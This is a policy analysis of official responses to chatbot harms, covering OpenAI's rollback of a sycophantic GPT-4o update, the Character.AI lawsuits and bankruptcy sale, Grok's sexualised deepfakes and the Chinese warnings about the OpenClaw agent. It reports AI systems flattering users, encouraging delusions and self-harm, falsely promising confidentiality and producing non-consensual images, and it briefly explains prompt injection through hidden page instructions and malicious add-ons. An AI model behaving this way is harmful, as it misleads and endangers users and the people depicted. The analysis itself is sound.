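In April 2025 OpenAI replaced a faulty version of GPT-4o, the AI model behind its ChatGPT chatbot, about four days after finishing its release, although no government had issued an alert. By comparison, US airlines waited 20 months for a corrected 737 MAX. OpenAI's response is a useful baseline for judging the official warnings about chatbots because it shows how fast a developer can act when it wants to.

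### OpenAI withdraws an update

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. It also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied.

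OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers to correct ones. OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it first liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead, a decision it later called wrong. It finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring use and feedback, it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce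 the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and paying users were due to follow on Tuesday.

OpenAI could do this because it hosts the model. People who use ChatGPT send text to OpenAI's computers and receive a reply, so when the company changes the model on its servers, every user gets the change without having to update anything. By contrast, Qualys's customers still had 9% of their flaw records open a year after CISA listed the flaws, and Peloton had to reach the owners of 125,000 treadmills.

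Hosting helps only once the developer has noticed the behaviour and decided it is a problem. GPT-4o's flattery annoyed many people at once, and they complained in public, but a chatbot that encourages one person's delusion over several months may please that person the whole time. Companies that sell AI companions (chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner) also have a commercial reason to keep users attached.

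### The evidence of harm

In December 2025 a group of attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, wrote to AI companies about the reported harms. The Attorneys General (2025) listed several deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California, and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. They also listed domestic violence, poisoning and hospital admissions for psychosis. In many of these cases, they wrote, a chatbot had encouraged a user's delusions or assured the user that these were not delusions.

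Most of this evidence came from the press. Seven of the nine items on the list cite news or magazine articles, and another cites a medical report on a single patient with bromide poisoning. The item on the Florida suicide cites a court order in a lawsuit against Character.AI, a service on which people create and talk to AI characters, but the judge issued that order before any trial of the facts. Character.AI settled several such lawsuits in early 2026 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*), so no jury decided whether its chatbots had caused the harm in those cases.

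The attorneys general also gave ten examples of disturbing conversations with children, such as a chatbot telling a child how to hide from their parents that they had stopped taking psychiatric medication. They said parents had reported these conversations, but for eight of the ten they cited a single investigation by the campaign group ParentsTogether Action, in which adults had used accounts registered to children. The investigation is good evidence of what Character.AI's chatbots could say to a child, but much weaker evidence of how often real children had such conversations.

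None of this gives a rate of harm, like the FDA's estimate that 1 in 350 women having fibroid surgery had a hidden sarcoma. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users. If they died by suicide at the overall American rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year, around 2,800 would die each year even if the chatbots had no effect. (The true baseline may be quite different, since many users are young and many live elsewhere.) A handful of cases therefore can't show that chatbots raise the suicide rate, especially since lonely or distressed people may be more likely to use them. But a regulator does not need a rate to object to a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm, because the conversations themselves are enough to show a hazard, even if its size is unknown.

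Many children are exposed to the risks of chatbots. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, reports that among Australian children who had used an AI companion or assistant, 20% used one at least daily and 20% had asked for advice about their mental health or wellbeing.

The boy in the California case died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Withdrawing that update and restoring an earlier version therefore could not have fixed any fault in ChatGPT that may have contributed to his death.

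### Advice to parents and demands on companies

Governments addressed two groups. Parents could limit a child's use of a chatbot but not change how it behaved, while companies could do both.

| Date | Issued by | Main audience | Request | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 February 2025 | eSafety | Parents, carers and teachers | Talk to children and limit their use | None |
| 25 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general | 13 AI companies | Stop sexualised conversations with children | None, but a threat to sue under existing law |
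| September 2025 | FTC | 7 companies | Explain how they test for and limit harm to children | Companies must answer |
| 23 October 2025 | eSafety | 4 companion companies | Explain how they keep users safe | Companies must answer or risk penalties |
| 9 December 2025 | 42 attorneys general | 13 AI companies | Commit to 16 safeguards by 16 January 2026 | None, but a threat to sue under existing law |

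The Australian advisory is closest to an ordinary hazard alert. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued online safety advisory on risks of AI chatbots* dates it to 18 February 2025, before any of the American letters. eSafety counted more than 100 companion apps and warned that they could draw children into harmful conversations about sex, drugs and suicide. It told parents to use parental controls, set limits and help children cut down gradually. It also advised them to talk to their children about the subject, although some parents feared this would make children curious.

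This advice can help families who already know about the problem, but it does little for a child whose parents have never heard of the app, and it does not change the chatbot itself. The advisory recommended that companies design products for safety from the start and noted that eSafety had enforcement powers under Australia's Online Safety Act.

Eight months later, eSafety used the Act to make four companion services, including Character.AI, answer questions about how they protected children. The services faced penalties of up to A$49.5 million if they did not respond (Gordon and Levitan, 2025, *eSafety Commissioner issues notices to 4 AI companies*). In March 2026, eSafety reported that none of the four had meaningful age checks. Most relied on users to state their own age (CADE, *Australia regulator warns AI companions pose risks to children online*).

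The August letter followed a news report about Meta's internal guidelines, which had let its chatbots flirt with eight-year-olds and play out romantic scenes with them, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025). The attorneys general wrote to Meta and 12 others, including OpenAI, Google and Character.AI. They acknowledged that government watchdogs had been too slow to deal with social media, and ended with a warning quoted by 404 Media (2025): "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it."

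In September, the FTC (2025) instead ordered seven companies to explain how they develop characters, make money from users' attention, enforce age limits and test for harm before and after release. The companies had to reply, but the FTC was conducting a study with no specific enforcement purpose and did not ask them to change anything.

### The December letter

The December letter was much more detailed than the August one. The attorneys general asked companies to test models for sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, let independent auditors examine the models, and keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions. They also asked for a permanent warning on the screen where people type and for safeguards suited to the user's age.

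The attorneys general also asked for "well-documented recall procedures" for chatbots whose dangerous outputs a company could not stop, and cited the CPSC's recall checklist as an example. Recalling a physical product means finding goods already in people's homes, but a company can recall a hosted chatbot by restoring an older model or switching the service off. OpenAI had already restored an older model without being asked.

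A recall of this kind would not meet all of the attorneys general's requests. They also wanted companies to log incidents publicly, publish target response times, such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs, and directly notify users who had received potentially harmful replies. OpenAI changed its system prompt on the day it decided GPT-4o's behaviour was unacceptable, so it would probably have met a 24-hour target counted from that decision, but it would have missed one counted from the release. It also published a general explanation, but this would not tell a particular user that the model had wrongly encouraged them to do something dangerous.

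Companies had 38 days to commit to the changes and propose meeting times. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* notes that such joint letters have no legal force and that California and Texas did not sign. But the attorneys general argued that the chatbots might already be breaking state laws on defective products, deceptive practices, children's privacy and unlicensed mental health advice. A company that ignored the letter would have a harder time claiming later that it had not known about the danger, as Equifax found after the 2017 software alert.

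Such threats can take a long time to become lawsuits. Gizmodo notes that 37 attorneys general wrote to insurers about the opioid crisis in 2017, and that one of the 37, West Virginia's, sued UnitedHealth in December 2025 over what seemed to be related issues. At least one state moved faster on chatbots. Kentucky signed the December letter and has since filed a complaint against Character.AI. It remains unsettled how far such letters can go before they breach the constitutional limits on officials who press companies about speech.

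### What the companies changed

The main changes, set beside the events that came just before them, do not follow the letters closely.

| Date | Change | Events shortly before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Character.AI restricts sexual conversations with minors | The family of the Florida teenager sues, on the same day |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws the GPT-4o update | Users complain |
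| August 2025 | Meta deletes its guidance allowing romantic talk with children, then stops its chatbots discussing romance or self-harm with teenagers | Reuters asks about the guidance; the attorneys general write four days before the second change |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | The California teenager's parents sue in August |
| October–November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Lawsuits, press reports, questions from regulators and new state laws |
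| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages; Meta suspends teenagers' access to its AI characters | The December letter's deadline passes; Meta prepares for a child safety trial in New Mexico |

Meta seems to have responded more to the press than to the attorneys general. It deleted the worst passage after Reuters asked about it, before the article appeared and well before the attorneys general wrote. Their letter may have hastened the second change, but Meta was already under pressure from Congress by then.

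OpenAI announced its parental controls a week after the California family sued. It introduced age estimates in January 2026, within days of the attorneys general's deadline, but it had announced them the previous September, so the December letter can't have prompted the plan. A better test of the letter's effect would be whether companies adopted measures that only the attorneys general were demanding, such as recall procedures and direct notices to users. It is unclear how many of the 13 companies did.

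### Why Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI made the biggest change. Fortune (2025) reported that on 29 October 2025 the company announced it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day at first, then progressively less. It also introduced a system to check ages and promised teenagers other activities, such as making videos with their characters. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company described these steps as more conservative in many respects than those of its peers.

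The announcement came more than eight months after Australia's advisory, 65 days after the August letter, about six weeks after the FTC's orders, and less than a week after eSafety's legal notices. With so many events close together, the dates alone don't show what caused it.

Character.AI said it acted because it had seen news reports raising questions and had received questions from regulators. Futurism noted that the company's post did not mention the lawsuits. A company being sued has reason to leave them out, so the omission is weak evidence about whether they influenced it. If "questions from regulators" is accurate, it fits the FTC's orders and eSafety's notices better than the August letter, which consisted mostly of demands.

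The lawsuits probably deserve the most weight. The company had announced its first restrictions on the day the Florida family sued, as eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports, ten months before any attorney general's letter. More families then sued. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of them, said in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen another company "take responsibility in this manner". As the families' lawyer, he had an interest in presenting the ban as an admission.

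New state laws probably played a smaller part. California's governor signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, 16 days before the announcement, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, remind known minors every three hours to take a break, and take measures to keep sexually explicit content from them. New York's companion law, in force since 5 November 2025, also requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, along with regular reminders that the chatbot is not human.

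Neither law requires companies to exclude minors, so Character.AI went further than it had to. The California law may still have influenced the decision, because it lets people harmed by a violation sue for damages. A company that removes its underage users can expect fewer such claims.

The companion services Chai and Nomi received the same two letters as Character.AI, which allows a partial comparison. Both were among the four services that eSafety found had no meaningful age checks, which suggests that the letters were not enough by themselves to make companies introduce checks. However, Character.AI was also among the four, and eSafety's finding may describe the period before Character.AI introduced its new age checks.

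It is unclear how well the ban worked. ParentsTogether complained that Character.AI had not made clear how it would enforce the ban. Teenagers who lost access could have moved to many other companion apps, some with weaker protections. If many did, the ban reduced the overall danger to children by less than it reduced the danger on Character.AI.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Its court filing listed high costs first, then possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The warnings may have contributed to the company's failure, but the business was also expensive to run and did not bring in enough cash.

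Character.AI's bankruptcy created a new hazard because the company's assets included years of private conversations. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay between them. According to the states, the company had more than 21 million US accounts, of which 2.1 million belonged to minors.

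This time the attorneys general could put their demands to a judge. On 14 October, 39 states and the District of Columbia notified the bankruptcy court that any sale of Character.AI had to address child safety, age checks and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that this was not yet a formal objection, and at first it had little visible effect. In November, Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reported that the draft sale contract left out all nine of the states' conditions.

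On 14 November Character.AI chose an opening bidder for the app and its user data. The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day and offered $10 million. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backers secret, but the judge made it name them before it could use the bid to start the auction. Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the bid. Within a week of the bid, 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale. As of 30 November, the deal still put no privacy limits on the buyer, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026).

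Two days later the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it said that the buyer would keep the service running and receive no accounts or data belonging to users under 18. Adults' chat histories would transfer with their accounts. Disney won a separate licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million.

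Minors' data was excluded 12 days after the states' filing of 20 November. Close press coverage of the sale may also have contributed. But the states had more leverage than when they wrote their letters, because the company needed the court's approval to complete the sale and the states could ask the judge to refuse it.

The exclusion also has gaps. It can cover only the accounts that Character.AI knows belong to minors, and for years users could lie about their age. The buyer will also get the AI models, which keep anything they learned from a child's conversations even after the child's account is removed. Jones argues that the company may have built the models partly from data it had no legal right to collect, and wants the court to pause the sale until the court has established how they were built.

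The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expected to complete it around 31 December. Chatbot safety laws take effect in more states on 1 January 2027, according to AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026), and the attorneys general have told the court that the sale could violate those laws.

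## Sexualised images from Grok: notices, blocks and investigations in January 2026

In January 2026, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent a formal notice to the social network X about Grok, a chatbot that was producing sexualised images of real people. The ministry had published an advisory on AI in March 2024 that read in places like an order, and replaced it after fourteen days. That advisory was less clear than the US attorneys general had been when they wrote to chatbot companies and named the kinds of existing law they might enforce. Within two weeks of the Grok notice, other governments had made demands, opened investigations and imposed outright blocks.

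### India's advisory of March 2024

The ministry issued the advisory on 1 March 2024, before a general election. According to the Internet Governance Project, the advisory followed an answer by Google's Gemini chatbot to a journalist's question about the prime minister.

MeitY's advisory *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) "advised" platforms and other companies that carry users' content that they "must" get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to people in India. It also said they should tag anything that might serve as a deepfake with permanent metadata. The ministry "requested" immediate compliance and a status report within 15 days, and added that breaking the law could lead to prosecution.

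A company's lawyers would have had trouble working out which parts of the advisory were compulsory. The threat of prosecution applied to breaches of the Information Technology Act and its rules, not to the advisory itself. When the ministry told platforms to keep unlawful content off their services, it cited the rule that already required this. It cited no rule for the requirement to get permission before launching an untested model, so it is hard to see what offence a company would have committed by launching one without asking. Advisories are not binding rules under Indian law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*, from the Indian law firm JSA, questions which legal provision the ministry was relying on and points out that the ministry had never explained how to tell whether a model was "unreliable". All language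 models make mistakes, so the word could have covered every one of them.

Startups had complained that an approval process would favour big companies, which can afford the paperwork. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister, posted on X that the advisory applied only to large platforms and not to startups, although the text was addressed to "all intermediaries / platforms". Companies then had to decide whether a post on a minister's personal account could override an official document. Nachiappan writes in *India's Nimble AI Approach* that the government's clarifications "muddied the waters further".

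On 15 March, the day before the status reports were due, the ministry replaced the advisory. The new version dropped the reports and the need for permission, but kept the labelling and the warning about prosecution. Nachiappan sees the reversal as a sign of a nimble government. Two weeks is quick, but the ministry could have avoided much of the confusion by stating which points were optional and which law the others were based on.

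The FAA took the opposite approach with its fuel-switch bulletin. It stated clearly that its recommendations were not mandatory, and Air India skipped the inspections. A ministry might therefore see some advantage in leaving its legal position vague, because companies that are unsure may comply to be safe. But vagueness puts the most pressure on companies that are cautious or can't afford a legal dispute, and their products are not necessarily the most dangerous.

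### What Grok was doing

Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and is built into X, which Musk also controls. In late 2025 users began asking it to alter photographs of real people, with requests as simple as "remove her clothes", and Grok posted the results on X. The people targeted ranged from private citizens to film stars, and most were women. eSafety, the Australian regulator, had been receiving complaints since late 2025.

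xAI had advertised Grok's permissiveness, whereas OpenAI had treated GPT-4o's flattery as a mistake. *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes Grok as the only mainstream model marketed as sexually permissive, and it had a "Spicy Mode" for explicit material. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, the chatbot had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

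Musk held users responsible, saying that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Ireland's communications minister also blamed users rather than X. Malaysia's regulator initially said it would investigate individual users, before turning to the companies. A person who asks a chatbot to undress a classmate is responsible for doing so, but the police can only pursue users one at a time, usually after the image is public. xAI could make Grok refuse such requests from all users at once.

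### From the first notice to the restrictions

*Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) records government responses by date. The table combines this record with Reuters' *Factbox-Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026), which dates India's notice to 2 January. It also uses a later version of the factbox, published by The Herald as *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes*.

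| Date in January 2026 | Government action | Legal force | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | India tells X to take the images down and report within 72 hours | Notice alleging a breach of existing law, which put X's legal protection at risk | X replies, but India is not satisfied |
| 5 | Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, gives X until 9 January to explain itself | Demand from a regulator that can fine X | X replies on time; Grok limits image tools to paying users on 9 January |
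| 8 | The European Commission tells X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026 | Order, but only to preserve evidence | No direct effect on the images |
| 10 | Indonesia blocks Grok | Order cutting off access | X announces restrictions four days later |
| 11 | Malaysia restricts access to Grok until it has effective safeguards | Order cutting off access | Malaysia restores access later in January, after X adds safeguards |
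| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | Inquiry that could end in a fine or a ban | X announces restrictions two days later |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation | Inquiry that could lead to a lawsuit | X announces restrictions the same day |
| 26 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation | Inquiry that could end in a fine | Still undecided in early December |

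India's notice had a firmer legal basis than its 2024 advisory. The ministry accused X of failing to meet its "due diligence" duties under the Information Technology Act and its rules. Indian law protects a platform from liability for its users' posts only if the platform meets those duties. The notice itself could not remove this protection, but X had reason to worry that a court might.

The notice had little visible effect at first. *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported on 7 January, two days after the 72-hour deadline, that Grok was still making the images. The next day the Times of India reported that the government found X's first reply inadequate and would probably ask the company for more detail on its plans.

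The first change came on 9 January, seven days after India's notice, when Grok began limiting its image tools to paying subscribers. This was meant to stop anonymous users from abusing them. It probably reduced the number of images, since most people don't pay, and it made users easier to trace. But it didn't change what Grok would produce, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights noted that Grok could still undress women in pictures.

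X went further on 14 January with two measures, which Kapoor (2026) describes in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. It stopped the Grok account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for all users, including those who paid. It also blocked people from generating images of real people in underwear or similar clothing, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". X did not name the jurisdictions.

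The statement also covered only the use of Grok through X. Grok has its own app, and on 9 January three US senators had asked Apple and Google to enforce their app store rules because the abuse seen on X was still possible in that app.

Twelve days passed between India's notice and the main restrictions. OpenAI had taken about four days to withdraw its GPT-4o update, with no government involved. xAI may have needed time to build a filter that could recognise such requests, but because it hosts its own model, as OpenAI does, it could have switched off image editing altogether in the meantime.

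### How many images there were

The best early count came from AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, which analysed more than 20,000 Grok-generated images. More than half showed people in "minimal attire". Most of these people were women, and 2% appeared to be minors. The sample contained roughly 200 to 400 images of apparent children, depending on whether the 2% refers only to the revealing images or to all of them. Judging age from an image is unreliable, especially when AI has redrawn the body.

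Vergnolle gives a much larger total of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. At the rates AI Forensics found, the two figures are compatible if Grok produced between one million and a little over two million images in total, which is plausible with tens of millions of users.

The 23,000 images may not all have been child abuse material under the law. eSafety reviewed some of the reported examples involving children and found that they did not meet the threshold in Australian law. A picture of a child in a bikini can be sexualised and harmful without being illegal everywhere. Musk was using a narrower category than the researchers, which helps explain how he could say on 14 January that he was aware of "literally zero" naked images of minors.

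### Whether the restrictions held

Evidence from after 14 January comes mainly from people who tested Grok or looked at what it was hosting. These checks can show that a safeguard has failed, but not how many images Grok was making compared with before.

The safeguards had gaps. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users told it that the people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). This is a serious failure because the requests contained the information Grok needed to refuse. A filter that looks only for certain words, such as "bikini", could easily miss such requests, though it is unclear how X's filter worked.

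In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI images still on Grok's platform. This is weaker evidence that the restrictions on making images had failed, because some of the images may have dated from before January, but it suggests that xAI had not cleared out existing images. In its notice, India had asked X both to take down existing content and to prevent more.

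Governments seem to have relied partly on promises when deciding to lift their blocks on Grok. Malaysia restored access after X added safeguards. The Philippines, which had also blocked Grok, said it would restore access after the developer pledged to remove the image-manipulation tools. A country that lifts a block because of a pledge needs a way to check that the company has kept the pledge, and can reimpose the block if it has not.

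### Why X changed course

India's notice was probably not enough by itself. Grok was still making the images when the deadline passed, and the first response was a paywall. Similarly, Malaysia's regulator complained that X and xAI had not dealt with the problem despite receiving notices, and then restricted access to Grok.

The blocks are a more likely reason for X's restrictions. They took effect immediately and took users away from xAI, and Malaysia set a clear condition for lifting its block. X announced its main restrictions four days after the first block. But the timing fits Ofcom's investigation even better, and Ofcom had warned that X could face a large fine or a ban in the UK. Apple and Google could have done more damage than any single country by removing the apps from their stores, but it is unknown whether they pressured X privately.

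California's investigation probably influenced X least, although X acted on the same day. Kapoor reports that the European Commission commented on X's "additional measures" before X published its statement, so X had apparently already decided on at least some of them and told the Commission.

The wording of the restrictions suggests that X was thinking about legal risk, because a company worried mainly about its reputation would have had little reason to leave the image generator available wherever the law allowed it. But X limited photo editing everywhere, including in places where no regulator had acted. It may have done this because of public anger, or because one rule is simpler to run than many.

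Because so many governments acted within five days, researchers can't tell from the dates how much each one contributed. The country-by-country block could in principle provide a better test. If X published the list of countries and the number of images users generated in each country, researchers could compare countries on the list with similar countries that were not, much as Bitsight compared federal agencies with other organisations. This would measure the effect of the extra restriction, though users who hid their location would make the result less accurate.

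For now, the most reasonable reading is that the notices got X's attention, but X introduced the restrictions because it risked losing whole markets. Malaysia provides the most direct support for this, since its regulator tried a notice before imposing a block.

### Investigations that outlasted the emergency

The investigations have moved much more slowly than the blocks. On 14 October 2026, nine months after opening its case, Ofcom said it was now deciding whether X had met its legal duties. It had also found that some people who had not verified their age could still reach pornography on X. X fixed this, and Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content and the handling of complaints. At the same time, Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok, so the investigation may have influenced X's behaviour even without a decision.

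A week earlier, Ofcom's head of online safety had written to a House of Lords committee to explain why the regulator can't act faster (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Only a court can grant orders that block a service or cut off its income. Ofcom can ask for an interim order before it finishes an investigation, but in practice it needs about as much evidence as for a full order. Griffiths suggested a new power to make a company take interim action in urgent cases, with suitable limits and safeguards.

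Such a power might have let Ofcom order X to switch off image editing in the first week of January. But a regulator could also use it against lawful speech before anyone had tested the regulator's evidence. Musk had already called efforts to stop the images an "excuse for censorship". A short time limit and a quick appeal would reduce this risk. An order limited to one feature would also be less drastic than Indonesia's block on the whole chatbot.

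Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, but by October it had collected only £135,000 of the more than £7 million in fines it had imposed under the Online Safety Act, or about 2%. Griffiths explained that most of the fined companies were small and based abroad, and he expected larger ones to be more likely to pay. X would therefore be more likely to pay than most if Ofcom fined it.

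In France, prosecutors raided X's Paris office on 3 February and ordered Musk to answer questions in April. Their criminal investigation also covers issues beyond Grok, including alleged bias in X's algorithms. Britain's privacy regulator opened its own investigation on the same day.

The European Commission is acting under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, rather than its separate powers over general-purpose AI models. The Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. According to Vergnolle, X did not assess Grok as a risk in any of the three annual risk reports it has published. In one, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

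The case therefore depends partly on whether Grok is part of X's service. If Grok were a separate product with the same owner, X could argue that it had no duty to assess Grok. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the two and concluded that each of Grok's three versions is either part of X or a related system that X should have assessed. The argument looks strong for the version in X, where Grok published its images directly, but is less obvious for the separate app.

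The Commission had reached no decision by 3 December, more than ten months after its investigation began. An earlier case suggests this is normal. In late 2025, after a two-year investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million for blue checkmarks it considered deceptive. X is challenging that fine in court, and *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US government has backed the challenge. A fine over Grok could meet the same resistance, so X may not have to pay anything for years.

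### The EU bans "nudification" tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexually explicit images of real people without their consent. The provisions, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), prohibit anyone from selling, deploying or using a system that generates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, unless the person has explicitly agreed. They also ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

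The ban still allows providers to offer image models with adequate safeguards, such as a way of detecting abuse (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). A general image generator can therefore stay on the market if it reliably refuses abusive requests, but regulators will have to decide how reliable it must be. This could be difficult, because the Reuters tests of Grok showed that a safeguard can fail in some cases after a company announces it.

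The ban may also not cover much of what Grok produced in January. Many of the images that caused the outcry showed women in bikinis or underwear, which does not obviously count as showing "intimate parts". The Commission has published draft guidelines on interpreting the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. If the final guidelines define the phrase narrowly, X's own restrictions on revealing clothing would go further than the law.

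Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law and would rather see the Commission enforce the ones it has. This criticism is fair for X, which the Digital Services Act already required to deal with these risks. But the Act's risk duties apply only to very large services. Most websites that exist to undress people in photographs are much smaller, and the new ban targets them directly.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited of those websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. Together the ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide traffic. Their main attempt to comply with the law seemed to be a box in which users confirmed that they had consent.

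Mantzarlis and a colleague also tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who did not exist. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight started undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Using an invented person avoided harming anyone, but the test did not prove a breach because the ban protects identifiable real people. Some of the sites might have refused a real photograph, though this is unlikely. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process pictures or a legal way to test the sites with donated photographs.

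A first-day check is weak evidence of how well the ban will eventually work. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and people can complain to them or go to court themselves. But an anonymous website owner outside Europe has little to fear from a large fine, like the overseas sellers who ignore the CPSC. The Commission seems to expect this, because on the first day it also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps out of their stores, search results and social networks. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, app stores are often the main way people reach these apps.

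Removing the underlying models will be harder. At least two of the sites were sending photographs to a model they labelled Qwen. Qwen is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so Alibaba can't restrict it the way xAI restricted Grok. Regulators instead have to deal with each website or the companies that keep it online, which for many of these sites include Google and the internet services company Cloudflare.

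## OpenClaw: China's security warnings about an AI agent

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers or on rented servers. Its code is open source, so anyone can download, copy and alter it, and no company can switch it off for everyone. Between 5 February and 22 March 2026, Chinese cybersecurity bodies published five advisory warnings about OpenClaw. Some state bodies and banks also told their staff not to install it, while local governments were offering companies money to build on it.

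### Why users give it so much access

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw in November 2025. It connects an AI model such as ChatGPT or Claude to a user's files, browser and accounts, and lets the model act on them. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), from the Singapore government, describes people messaging OpenClaw on WhatsApp or Telegram to have it draft emails or coordinate schedules. An assistant needs access to a mailbox to answer email, so people who want more help have to grant more access, and any failure then does more damage.

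Some of the danger comes from weak settings. OpenClaw receives commands through a gateway that is meant to accept them only from the user's own computer, but on many copies it is open to the whole internet. An information security centre under China's Ministry of Public Security blamed the default configuration, as Zhao reports in *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw* (2026). The centre said that remote users did not have to prove who they were and that the software might store passwords and chats unencrypted. *ASTELD* (2026) instead attributes the open gateways to faulty installation, cloud hosting and users' own choices. The cause matters because the maintainers can correct a bad default in the next version, but not a choice that a user made on purpose.

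Users can also install add-ons, called skills, from a marketplace named ClawHub. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing one required a single file and an account more than a week old. On 1 February the security company Koi Security disclosed that attackers were planting malicious add-ons there, and by 5 February investigators had traced at least 1,184 of them to twelve accounts. The add-ons stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallet data, among other things. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 335, on a marketplace that hosted more than 5,700 add-ons.

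Hostile instructions in ordinary text are harder to guard against. A language model receives both its user's request and the web page it is reading as text, and can treat instructions on the page as if they came from the user. An attacker can therefore hide commands in a page and wait for an agent to read it.

OpenClaw can also do harm with no attacker involved. China's national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand a request and delete important emails (Liao and Chen, 2026, *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*). One user reported that it sent hundreds of unwanted messages after gaining access to iMessage. Mistakes like these are dangerous behaviour by the model itself, whereas an open gateway is an ordinary security flaw, and the Chinese warnings covered both kinds of problem.

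### Five public warnings and some private orders

The industry ministry issued the first warning on 5 February through its National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), as CGTN (2026) reported. The warning came quickly, four days after Koi's disclosure and, judging by the version number, only a week after the maintainers fixed a critical flaw with version 2026.1.29.

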